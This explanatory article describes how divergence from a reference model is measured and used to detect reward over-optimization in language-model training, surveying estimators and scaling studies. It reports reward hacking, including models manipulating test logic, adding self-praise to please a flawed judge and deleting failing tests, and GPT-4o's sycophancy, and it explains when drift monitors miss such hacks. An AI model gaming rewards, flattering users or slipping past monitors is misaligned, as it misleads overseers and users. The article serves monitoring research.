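# Drift from a reference language model as an early warning of over-optimization

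## What a drift monitor is meant to warn of

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and writes by drawing one token after another. Developers first train it to imitate a very large body of text and then, usually, a smaller set of good example answers. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of answer more likely. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want, so it can keep rising while the answers get worse, and the developers may take a while to notice.

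A drift monitor is meant to detect over-optimization earlier. It compares the model in training with the model it started as and raises an alarm when the two have moved suspiciously far apart. Because it does not evaluate the quality of answers, it takes few resources to run, but it cannot, on its own, distinguish a harmful change from a welcome one.

### One training step

The oldest widespread form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to teach models to summarize posts from the website Reddit. They first paid people to compare pairs of summaries, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which summary a person would prefer. A training step then goes roughly like this:

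1. The training program picks a prompt, here a Reddit post.
2. The policy, meaning the language model in training seen as a probability distribution over responses, writes a summary.
3. The reward model reads the post and the summary and returns one number, the proxy reward.
4. The reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, computes how probable it finds the same summary. The program takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities and subtracts a small multiple of it from the reward.
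5. An optimization algorithm adjusts the policy's weights, so that summaries with a high net reward become more probable and those with a low one less.

Suppose the proxy reward is 2.0 and the policy's summary is about 400 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The log-ratio is then about 6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A coefficient of 0.05 makes the penalty 0.3, leaving a net reward of 1.7. Averaging this log-ratio over many of the policy's own responses gives the KL divergence, the most common measure of drift. Implementations usually give the reward once, at the end of the response, and spread the penalty over its tokens, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

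Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps most of this loop but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether a program passes its tests. The policy typically writes a batch of responses to each prompt. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used between 16 and 64 in its coding experiments. RLVR can also keep the comparison with a reference model. GRPO is a common RLVR algorithm, and the loss given for it in the *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's popular open-source training library, includes a term for distance from the reference policy. For essays or medical advice, where no automatic check exists, some developers have a second language model grade the responses against a written rubric.

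### Score and quality

The true reward is the quality that the proxy reward is meant to measure, such as how good a summary is or whether a program does what its user needs. Every proxy misses some of it. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small improvements to summaries, then compared the edited versions with the originals. When the edit made the summary shorter, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Training a policy against such a reward model encourages longer summaries.

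Over-optimization is training past the point where the true reward begins to fall even though the proxy reward keeps rising. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model scores well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure, whereas an over-optimized model scores well on both, but the measure itself is flawed. Scoring responses to new prompts with the same reward model would therefore not reveal over-optimization.

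The run below is invented, with both rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training step | Proxy reward | True reward | Drift (nats) | Responses that hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 3 | 1% |
| 200 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 6 | 4% |
| 300 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 10 | 15% |
| 400 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 17 | 50% |
| 500 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 26 | 80% |
| 600 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 34 | 93% |

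The people running the training see the proxy reward at every step, and they can also compute the drift. They do not see the true reward or the share of hacked responses unless they stop to measure them. The model at step 600 has the highest proxy reward so far, but it is worse than the model they started with.

The last column counts reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Deng and colleagues list the forms it takes in coding, where models manipulate the evaluation logic or exploit the program that runs the tests. Over-optimization refers instead to the curve, in which true reward eventually turns down. The literature doesn't separate the terms consistently. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), counts over-optimization among the synonyms or near relations of reward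 hacking. The distinction matters for a monitor because reward hacking can appear well before the downturn. In the invented run, 4% of responses already show reward hacking at step 200, while genuine improvement elsewhere still raises the average. True reward turns down only once the hacked responses lower the average by more than the rest of the training raises it.

### Why task metrics can be late

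Instead of watching drift, a team could measure quality directly and often. Human judgement is the best measure for many tasks, but it is expensive. To compare one pair of models on a story-continuation task, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, collected 1,024 four-way comparisons and had three people rate each one. Few teams would pay for over 3,000 judgements every hundred training steps.

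Evaluations run at intervals or at the end, so training can go wrong in between. Ziegler and colleagues gathered human labels throughout their runs and still often discovered drops in label quality only after training was over. In one run, a bug flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the model wrote fluent but sexually explicit text, which labelers had been told to rate lowest. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished. Although this was a bug rather than reward hacking, the delay had the same cause.

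Frequent evaluation does not help if the evaluation misses the same faults as the reward. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway and began to withdraw it within days. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the live test relied partly on those same ratings, so it was poorly suited to detect faults that the reward had encouraged.

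A controlled experiment shows the same weakness in a benchmark. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, against an AI judge with a deliberately added flaw, a bonus for responses that contain self-praise. The model learned to collect the bonus. Its score on a strict instruction-following benchmark fell from 31.7 to 23.7, whereas training without the flaw raised it to 33.3. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that also relies on an AI judge, the hacking model scored 10.5, slightly above its starting score of 10.3. The researchers suspect that the hacked style happens to suit that judge. The model's score on a third benchmark, for writing, did fall, so a wide enough set of tests may detect what a single test misses, though running more tests takes more work.

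### The penalty and the reading

This kind of training first measured drift in order to limit it. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used hand-written rewards, such as the rules of music theory, to try to improve networks that generated melodies and molecular structures. They did not fully trust those rewards, because no list of rules captures what makes a melody good. They therefore kept a fixed copy of each network after it had learned from data, and penalized the new network for diverging from that copy. The method came from KL control, a branch of control theory.

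*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the earlier penalty on drift to conversation. The rewards came from logged chats and included the user's sentiment, the length of the conversation and whether the chatbot asked questions. Without the penalty, one chatbot asked a question on every turn and filled every reply to the 30-token limit with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Human users rated the penalized chatbots significantly higher. The paper also plots divergence from the original model during training, which rose quickly and kept rising for the unpenalized models. This is an early example of measuring drift, though the researchers used the measurement to explain a failure they already knew about.

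Ziegler and colleagues then applied the penalty to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to keep the policy varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores were meaningful. On the storytelling tasks, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent. When they removed it and rewarded positive sentiment, the model produced strings like "easily easily easily!" A year later, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies under penalties of different weights and found that people's preference for the summaries first rose and then fell as the policies optimized harder. Lambert, in *Regularization*, calls a KL penalty against a reference model the most popular restraint in RLHF implementations as of 2026.

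The same measure of drift can serve as both a penalty and a monitor. A penalty is part of the training objective, so it changes what the policy learns at every step. A monitor affects training only when a person, or a rule that a person wrote, acts on its reading. According to Lambert, researchers follow KL divergence closely during training and take a very large value as a possible sign of a bug or a broken model. This is a much coarser use than early warning of reward hacking.

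The two jobs also interfere with each other. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same penalty coefficient but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore used a controller to adjust the coefficient continually, by at most 2% at a time, to hold the divergence at a chosen value, such as 10 nats when they rewarded positive sentiment. Under such a controller the divergence stays near its target by design, so measuring it gives little information about whether the run is going well. Any extra pull away from the reference model would show up in the coefficient instead.

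Hugging Face notes that its TRL library logs the KL divergence only if the penalty coefficient is non-zero. A team that sets the coefficient to zero to let its model learn more freely therefore loses the reading unless it computes the divergence separately. This takes little computation, because the reference model only has to process each response once and doesn't generate any text. The survey by Wang and colleagues rates KL tracking as low in overhead, but criticizes it because a single number for the whole distribution doesn't show the direction in which the policy has moved.

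### Onset, alarm and lead time

Whether a warning came early depends on the onset of reward hacking, the training step at which it begins by some stated criterion, and criteria differ. Deng and colleagues take the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack. In the experiments with flawed judges, Wang and colleagues required both a sufficient gap between the flawed judge's score and a clean judge's, and a sufficient share of high-scoring responses that use the shortcut. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the onset step that came up most often. For most flaws, the choice of thresholds moved the onset by less than 50 steps, but for one, a bonus for a particular output format, the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443. A claim that a monitor gave 100 steps' notice therefore means little unless the criterion is known.

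Earlier runs of the same recipe don't precisely predict when over-optimization will begin either. Deng and colleagues trained models with eight recipes, ten times each, changing only the random seed. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five, they were off by 24% on average.

In the invented run, the onset is at step 400 by the criterion of half the responses. Suppose the team pays for a human evaluation every 300 steps and has set its drift alarm at 8 nats. At step 300, the model gets its best evaluation so far, but the drift reading is 10 nats, which sets off the alarm. The next evaluation, at step 600, shows the collapse. The lead time is the number of training steps between the alarm and the moment the task metrics show the problem, so here it is 300. The alarm also comes 100 steps before the onset. If the team stopped to read some responses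 at step 300, it would find about one in seven hacked, and it would still have the best version of the model.

In a second hypothetical run, the policy reaches 10 nats by step 300 because it has learned a format that users really do prefer, and its true reward keeps rising. This is a false alarm, and the team wastes time investigating it or, if they act on it without checking, loses a good model. In a third run, the policy learns to end each answer with a sentence of self-praise and changes little else. Its drift never passes 6 nats, so the alarm never goes off and the team doesn't learn of the problem until the evaluation. This is a miss, as is an alarm that comes only after the evaluation. The team could lower the threshold to 5 nats to catch the third run, but the alarm would then go off at step 200 in the first run, while its true reward was still rising, and earlier than before in the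 second.

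## How divergence from the reference model is measured

KL divergence has a single definition, but training programs estimate it in several ways, and plausible estimates for the same model can differ several-fold. An alarm threshold of 8 nats is therefore hard to interpret unless the team knows what its logging code averages and over which text.

### From one token to a whole response

With p for the policy's probabilities and q for the reference model's, the average log-ratio from the previous section is, for a prompt x and responses y:

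KL(p ‖ q) = average over y from p of [ log p(y|x) − log q(y|x) ]

The KL divergence is zero if every response has the same probability under both models, and positive otherwise. For example, if the only possible next tokens are A, B and C, the policy might give them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reference 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each token contributes its probability under the policy times its log-ratio: 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.2355 for A, 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.0811 for B, and 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.0693 for C. The sum is about 0.085 nats.

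A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of the token log-ratios. At each position, averaging the log-ratio over all possible next tokens, weighted by the policy's probabilities, gives the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. The divergence for whole responses is therefore the expected sum of these per-token divergences over text generated by the policy (Tang and Munos, 2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*). If the distributions above held at each of 100 positions, the total would be 8.5 nats.

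Nobody can compute that total exactly for a real model, because there are infinitely many possible responses. The next-token divergences can be computed exactly, because the vocabulary is finite and both models already compute a probability for every token in it. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) estimates the total by sampling one response from the policy for each of 256 prompts, summing the exact next-token divergences at every position in each response, and averaging the sums. For the largest model, it uses only 32 prompts to save computation.

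### The two directions

Swapping p and q in the three-token example gives 0.092 nats instead of 0.085. The gap is much wider for rare tokens. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the policy raises it to one in a hundred, reducing all other tokens proportionally. The divergence is then 0.082 nats with the policy first but only 0.010 with the reference first, because the reference model almost never writes that token. If the policy instead lowers a token from one in a hundred to one in a million, the two values swap. Putting the policy first therefore makes the measure more sensitive to tokens the policy has started using than to tokens it has stopped using, and putting the reference first does the opposite.

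Training logs normally show the policy-first direction, since the program already has the policy's responses to score. This direction also suits monitoring for reward hacking, which usually involves something the model rarely did before. The names of the directions vary between sources, with Lambert calling the policy-first direction "reverse KL" and Tang and Munos using that name for the other one.

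The reference-first direction requires text from the reference model, but that model is frozen, so a team could generate the text once and score it with every later checkpoint. Lambert describes research that used this direction to predict how much of its earlier skills a model forgets.

### Estimates from sampled tokens

Many programs store only the probability of the token the policy chose. In the widely used blog post *Approximating KL Divergence*, Schulman (2020) compared three ways to estimate the divergence from such samples. Each uses the ratio r = q/p for the sampled token. Their values in the three-token example are as follows.

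| Estimator | Formula | If A | If B | If C | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log r | 0.336 | −0.405 | −0.693 | 0.085 | 0.391 |
| k2 | (log r)² / 2 | 0.057 | 0.082 | 0.240 | 0.080 | 0.054 |
| k3 | r − 1 − log r | 0.051 | 0.095 | 0.307 | 0.085 | 0.076 |

The simplest estimator, k1, is correct on average but noisy. It is negative whenever the policy chooses a token to which the reference model assigns a higher probability than the policy does, which here is 30% of the time. The average over a small batch can therefore be negative, although the true divergence never is. Replacing negative estimates with zero makes the estimate biased, as Zhang (2026) points out in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, and the logged drift would be too high.

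The k2 estimate is never negative on any sample, but it is somewhat biased. Schulman added r − 1 to k1 to get k3. That term averages zero over the policy's samples, so the mean stays correct, and k3 is never negative because log r is never greater than r − 1.

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of a single sample was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 40,000 independent samples with k1 but only about 200 with k3. At 0.5 nats, k3 had little advantage over k1, with a standard deviation of 1.7 times the true value compared with 2 times for k1, and the bias of k2 had grown from 0.2% to 25%.

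Schulman concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2, but on whole responses k3 can be much worse than k1. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and compared estimators on 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 applied to whole responses gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The tuned model occasionally wrote a negative review, which the original model was far more likely to write, so r was enormous. The researchers attribute k3's bias to numerical instability in computing r. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that k3 estimates for whole responses also had rare, extreme spikes in diffusion language models, which destabilized training. Most training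 libraries apply k3 token by token, which avoids multiplying hundreds of ratios together, although a single token can still produce a large value.

Amini and colleagues recommend the exact next-token calculation instead. It reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, so it needs about half as many responses as k1 for the same precision, and it never goes negative. But it uses more memory, because the program must hold a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) therefore compute the exact terms for only the k most probable tokens and estimate the rest from one extra sampled token. The result is unbiased for any k.

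A cruder shortcut lumps all the remaining tokens into a single category. Zhang proved that this underestimates the divergence by exactly the divergence inside that category, weighted by the category's probability. A drift monitor should take its list of top tokens from the policy, because a token that the policy has just made common may rank low in the reference model, and a list taken from the reference model would then lump it with the rest and hide it.

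### When the penalty differs from the reading

These estimators were designed to measure divergence, but training programs also use them as penalties, and an estimator that is correct on average can still push the weights in the wrong direction. Tang and Munos showed that if a program puts k1 in the loss function and lets the software differentiate it, the resulting gradient averages zero, so the penalty adds only noise. Used the same way, k3 pulls the policy towards the reference model, but it follows the gradient of the reference-first divergence. Of the three, only k2 gives the correct gradient for a single token, even though its value is biased.

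*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of using the KL estimators k1 and k3 when training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Subtracting k1 from the reward gave an unbiased gradient and stable training. Several runs with k1 in the loss became unstable, and runs that subtracted k3 from the reward collapsed. Training with k3 in the loss, as GRPO popularized, was stable despite its biased gradient, but it produced worse models than subtracting k1 from the reward.

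According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the training library verl has an option that uses the k3 estimator for the value of the KL divergence and the k2 estimator for its gradient.

Researchers agree less on whether the penalty should act on tokens or on responses. A response-level penalty penalizes each token for all the divergence that follows it, while a token-level one penalizes it only for its own. Tang and Munos regard the token-level version as incomplete, but Zhang and Ba found that the response-level version did not help with long chains of reasoning. Two runs with the same coefficient and logging formula can therefore drift by different amounts if one uses a token-level penalty and the other a response-level one.

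### When two readings are not comparable

Divergence can be reported as a total per response or an average per token. The total rises even if training merely makes answers longer. A policy with 0.02 nats of drift per token has a total of 4 nats on 200-token answers and 20 nats on 1,000-token answers. The per-token average can understate a change if answers also get longer. If a policy adds a trick worth 5 nats to each 200-token answer, the average rises by 0.025 nats per token, but by only half as much if the answers also double in length with ordinary text. Logging both figures with the mean response length helps distinguish these cases. Teams should also check whether the average pools all tokens or first averages within each response, because the second method gives more weight to tokens in short answers.

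Sampling temperature changes the reading too. A temperature below 1 sharpens the next-token distribution before the program draws from it. At a temperature of 0.5, the policy in the three-token example has probabilities of about 0.907, 0.074 and 0.019. The true divergence at temperature 1 is still 0.085 nats, but a log of the sharpened samples could show any of these values:

| What the program computes on tokens drawn at temperature 0.5 | Average reading (nats) |
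|---|---|
| Sharpened policy against ordinary reference | 0.39 |
| Sharpened policy against equally sharpened reference | 0.17 |
| Both models scored at temperature 1, with k1 | 0.26 |
| Both models scored at temperature 1, with k3 | 0.06 |

The last two rows should agree but don't, because the tokens no longer come from the distribution the program scores. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that in this case k3 estimates neither direction of KL. Top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, creates a similar mismatch.

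Reusing old samples can also bias the estimate. Training programs often generate a large batch and update the policy several times on it, so after the first update the tokens come from a slightly older policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report for a Chinese open-weight model, corrects the k3 estimator by multiplying each token's term by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one.

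The measured divergence also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a policy has drifted by 2 nats on mathematics problems and by 12 on essays. A batch split evenly between the two averages 7 nats, but a batch with three essays for every mathematics problem averages 9.5, even though the policy is the same. Using a fixed set of monitoring prompts removes this source of variation.

Large training systems usually generate text with one program, the sampling engine, and compute gradients with another, the trainer. Even with identical weights, the two programs round numbers differently. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows cases in which they assign the highest probability to different tokens. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a divergence of 0.0008 nats per token between a standard sampling engine and the trainer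 while training a model on its own responses under a teacher's guidance (*How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*).

That number is also the average difference between k1 logged with the policy's log-probabilities from the sampling engine and k1 logged with those from the trainer. The difference is negligible for short answers, but over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning it adds up to 8 nats, which equals the alarm threshold in the previous section's invented run. Yu and colleagues found more than 200 times as much mismatch in some configurations with lower numerical precision, older weights or added noise. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that matching the low-level code of the sampling engine and the trainer reduced the divergence between them to exactly zero.

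Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate rounding differences from the lag that arises when the sampling engine keeps old weights. In their experiments, the rounding differences stayed roughly constant, while the lag grew with the trainer's updates. A constant offset does little harm to a monitor that tracks a trend, as long as the engine doesn't change during the run. Lag is more serious, because some of their runs collapsed with no sign of trouble in the divergence measured on text from the old copy, probably because that text rarely covered the contexts where the updated policy had gone wrong.

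A KL value in a training log may measure the gap between the sampler and the trainer rather than divergence from the reference model. In the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert describes developers of tool-using models dropping the reference penalty and concentrating on the sampler–trainer gap. Moonshot AI's recent Kimi models, for example, use no reference policy in training. A small sampler–trainer gap does not show how far the model has moved since training began.

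Divergence from a moving reference model doesn't measure total drift from the starting model. Zhang and Ba replace the frozen reference with a running average of the policy's past weights, which lags behind the policy. If the policy keeps changing at a steady pace, its divergence from this average can level off while its distance from the starting model keeps growing. Other recipes periodically replace the reference with a recent checkpoint, which resets the measured divergence to zero. Monitoring cumulative drift therefore requires a separate copy of the starting model, regardless of which reference the penalty uses.

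### The formula for best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling optimizes without training: the reference model writes n responses, and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Researchers often compare it with reinforcement learning by plotting reward against KL, and for this they use a formula in place of an estimate:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation uses each response's rank u, the share of the reference model's responses that score below it. For a single response, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of n responses, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density is the formula above. The result is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats, for n = 16 and only 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

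The derivation assumes that no two responses tie and that no single response has appreciable probability. Beirami and colleagues showed in 2024 that in general the formula is only an upper bound. For example, if the reference model always writes the same answer to a prompt, choosing the best of 16 changes nothing and the true divergence is zero, but the formula still gives 1.84. The error matters most for prompts with short or nearly fixed answers.

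### Other divergences

KL divergence weights a change by its logarithm, so it grows slowly as a rare token becomes hundreds or thousands of times more likely. Three alternatives treat such changes differently:

- Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each model with the even mixture of the two and averages the two KL divergences. It can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats.
- Squared Hellinger distance is half the sum of (√p − √q)² over all tokens, with a maximum of 1.
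- Chi-squared divergence is the sum of (p − q)²/q and has no upper limit.

The table compares the two changes described earlier in this section: the mild shift among three tokens and the rise in a single token's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred.

| Measure | Mild shift among three tokens | One rare token made common |
|---|---|---|
| KL, policy first | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.022 | 0.0035 |
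| Squared Hellinger | 0.022 | 0.0049 |
| Chi-squared | 0.163 | 100 |

Policy-first KL is almost equal for the two changes. Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger give the rare token much less weight, while chi-squared gives it hundreds of times as much weight as the mild shift. When two distributions are close, the choice of divergence hardly matters because, as Schulman explains, divergences of this family all behave like the same quadratic function, up to a constant factor.

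The sensitivity of chi-squared makes it unreliable on small samples. The estimate is the average of p/q over the sampled tokens, minus 1. In the example, nearly all of it comes from the one token in a hundred with a ratio of 10,000. A short sample may contain no such tokens and give an estimate near zero. Researchers have tried chi-squared as a training penalty, but using it as a monitor requires either many samples or the full next-token distributions.

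### What the mean hides

Most logs record only the mean divergence over tokens and prompts. A mean of 0.01 nats per token could come from a slight change of style at every position. It could also come from a single token in each 500-token answer that is about 150 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, a log-ratio of 5 nats. If that token begins a command to delete a failing test, it matters more than the change of style.

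Averaging over prompts loses information in the same way. Suppose drift is 2 nats on 98% of prompts and 50 on the other 2%. The mean is just under 3 nats, which looks like ordinary progress, but the 99th percentile is 50. Logging a few quantiles over responses, such as the median and the 95th and 99th percentiles, would reveal the difference with no extra model computation. DeepSeek's training already uses per-response divergence to discard responses with below-average reward when the mean log-ratio between the sampling policy and the current one passes a threshold.

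Quantiles can show that the model has drifted on some prompts, and measuring each group of prompts separately helps show which ones. A team might plot separate curves for coding tasks with visible tests, coding tasks with hidden tests, and open-ended writing. Each group needs enough responses of its own, because an estimate from 20 prompts is far noisier than one from 1,000.

When a change affects only a few tokens, the program can log the largest per-token ratios with the surrounding text, so that a person can read what the policy has started to write. The maximum ratio is a poor alarm because it tends to rise with the number of tokens examined. Rounding errors can also produce some of the largest values, since Lambert's lecture shows that ratios between the sampling and training engines become extreme for improbable tokens. A safer alarm is the share of tokens whose log-ratio exceeds a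 fixed value, such as 5 nats, with both probabilities computed in the same engine and the same number of tokens examined each time.

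## What over-optimization experiments show about reward and divergence

A fixed threshold for a KL alarm only makes sense if true reward tends to start falling at a predictable divergence. Testing this requires measuring true reward many times during every run, which is expensive with human judges. In 2022, three OpenAI researchers avoided that expense by using a large reward model in place of the human judges, and many later experiments copy their design.

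### A reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI instruction-following model, as the true reward. With this "gold" model, they labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as better. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They optimized a policy against each proxy and scored its responses with the gold model.

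The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters. They optimized it with either best-of-n sampling, for which they computed the KL with the formula from the previous section, or PPO (proximal policy optimization), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. They mostly ran PPO without a KL penalty.

The paper gives an example of best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter proxy and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. With n = 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which scored 0.95 with the proxy and 0.55 with the gold model. Scores on a single question are noisy, and the gold model makes mistakes too, such as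 scoring the pothole answer above the sponge. Averaged over many questions, though, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell.

### The two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence in nats, and R the average gain in gold reward over the starting policy. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d (a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and can change with the proxy. The use of d, the square root of KL, comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). When a policy changes slightly, its reward grows in proportion to the change, while its KL from the starting point grows with the square of the change. Reward should therefore start out proportional to d. The b term describes how the gains shrink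 and then reverse.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). Squaring d gives the KL. The exponential makes the reinforcement learning peak very sensitive to the ratio of a to b, as these invented coefficients show:

| With a = 1 | b = 0.4 | b = 0.3 |
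|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n: KL at the peak (nats) | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Best-of-n: gain at the peak | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Reinforcement learning: KL at the peak (nats) | 20 | 106 |
| Reinforcement learning: gain at the peak | 1.8 | 3.1 |

The same change in b moves the best-of-n peak by a factor of 1.8 and the reinforcement learning peak by a factor of 5.3. Under reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while they could use a single value of a for every proxy size. A KL limit chosen for one reward model may therefore be much too low for a larger one and much too high for a smaller one.

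Small errors in the KL limit reduce the gain only slightly, because the curve is fairly flat near its peak. On the reinforcement learning curve, a run that stops at half the peak KL gets 95% of the maximum gain, and a run that stops at twice the peak KL gets 92%. Larger errors lose more, especially when the limit is too high. If the peak is at 106 nats, stopping at 20 gives about 80% of the maximum gain, but if the peak is at 20 nats, stopping at 106 gives only 38%.

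The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then found that its predictions held up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They chose the reinforcement learning curve because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried. That curve probably doesn't hold near d = 0, where its slope would be infinite. This is a problem for early warning, because a team fitting the curve during a run would have to start with data from that region.

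### Why the training log doesn't show the peak

Gao and colleagues trace the two coefficients to different flaws in the proxy. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, choosing responses with high proxy scores partly selects for positive noise. This lowers a, because the true reward rises by only a fixed fraction of the apparent gain, but it never makes the true reward fall.

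The true reward starts to fall only if something else goes wrong, and the researchers mostly blame responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The researchers expect this effect to account for most of b. It also explains why drift might predict over-optimization, since the proxy learned from responses typical of the starting policy and becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from them.

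The quantities in an ordinary training log do not show when the true reward starts to fall. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, even at divergences where the gold score was falling. Bai and colleagues had hoped that such regular relations would help researchers detect unexpected behaviour during training, but a run can follow them while its true reward declines. The divergence at which to raise an alarm therefore has to come from other runs in which someone measured the true reward.

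### What moved the peak and what didn't

Gao and colleagues found that policy size had little effect on over-optimization. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same as the smaller policy's. They tested only two sizes, however, and later experiments with other training methods had different results.

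PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimize. Best-of-n only chooses among responses that the starting policy already writes, so its KL grows slowly, while each reinforcement learning update builds on the policy that the last one produced. The researchers conclude that KL should not be used to compare how hard different methods have optimized. Some changes to a policy raise its KL without affecting either reward, and a tiny, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. Plotting gold score against proxy score made the two methods look much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak.

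The KL penalty worked like early stopping. Runs with different penalty coefficients reached the same gold score at the same KL, and a stronger penalty only made a run level off sooner. If this held generally, a team could change the coefficient without finding a new KL limit. However, the researchers warn that the result may depend on their training settings. Lambert, by contrast, writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL.

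Training the proxy on more comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization, once there were more than about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula linking the coefficients to the amount of data.

### Human judges

When Stiennon and colleagues varied the KL penalty in their summarization study, people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell as policies optimized harder. The reward model predicted continued improvement, and its scores eventually ran opposite to human judgement. One over-optimized policy had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the reference model, or more than 5 nats per token, since the task called for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens.

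When best-of-n was used to optimize ROUGE, a standard score for word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the reward models. Even though the task and selection method were the same, a divergence limit that suited the reward models would have been too high for ROUGE.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a way to check for over-optimization without asking people to judge every checkpoint. They split their human comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then optimized policies against a reward model from one half and scored them with one from the other. The two models' scores agreed closely early in training, but the held-out model's scores later fell behind. Lambert puts the separation at about 150,000 training samples in one such run. Among reward models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters,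 larger ones were harder to exploit.

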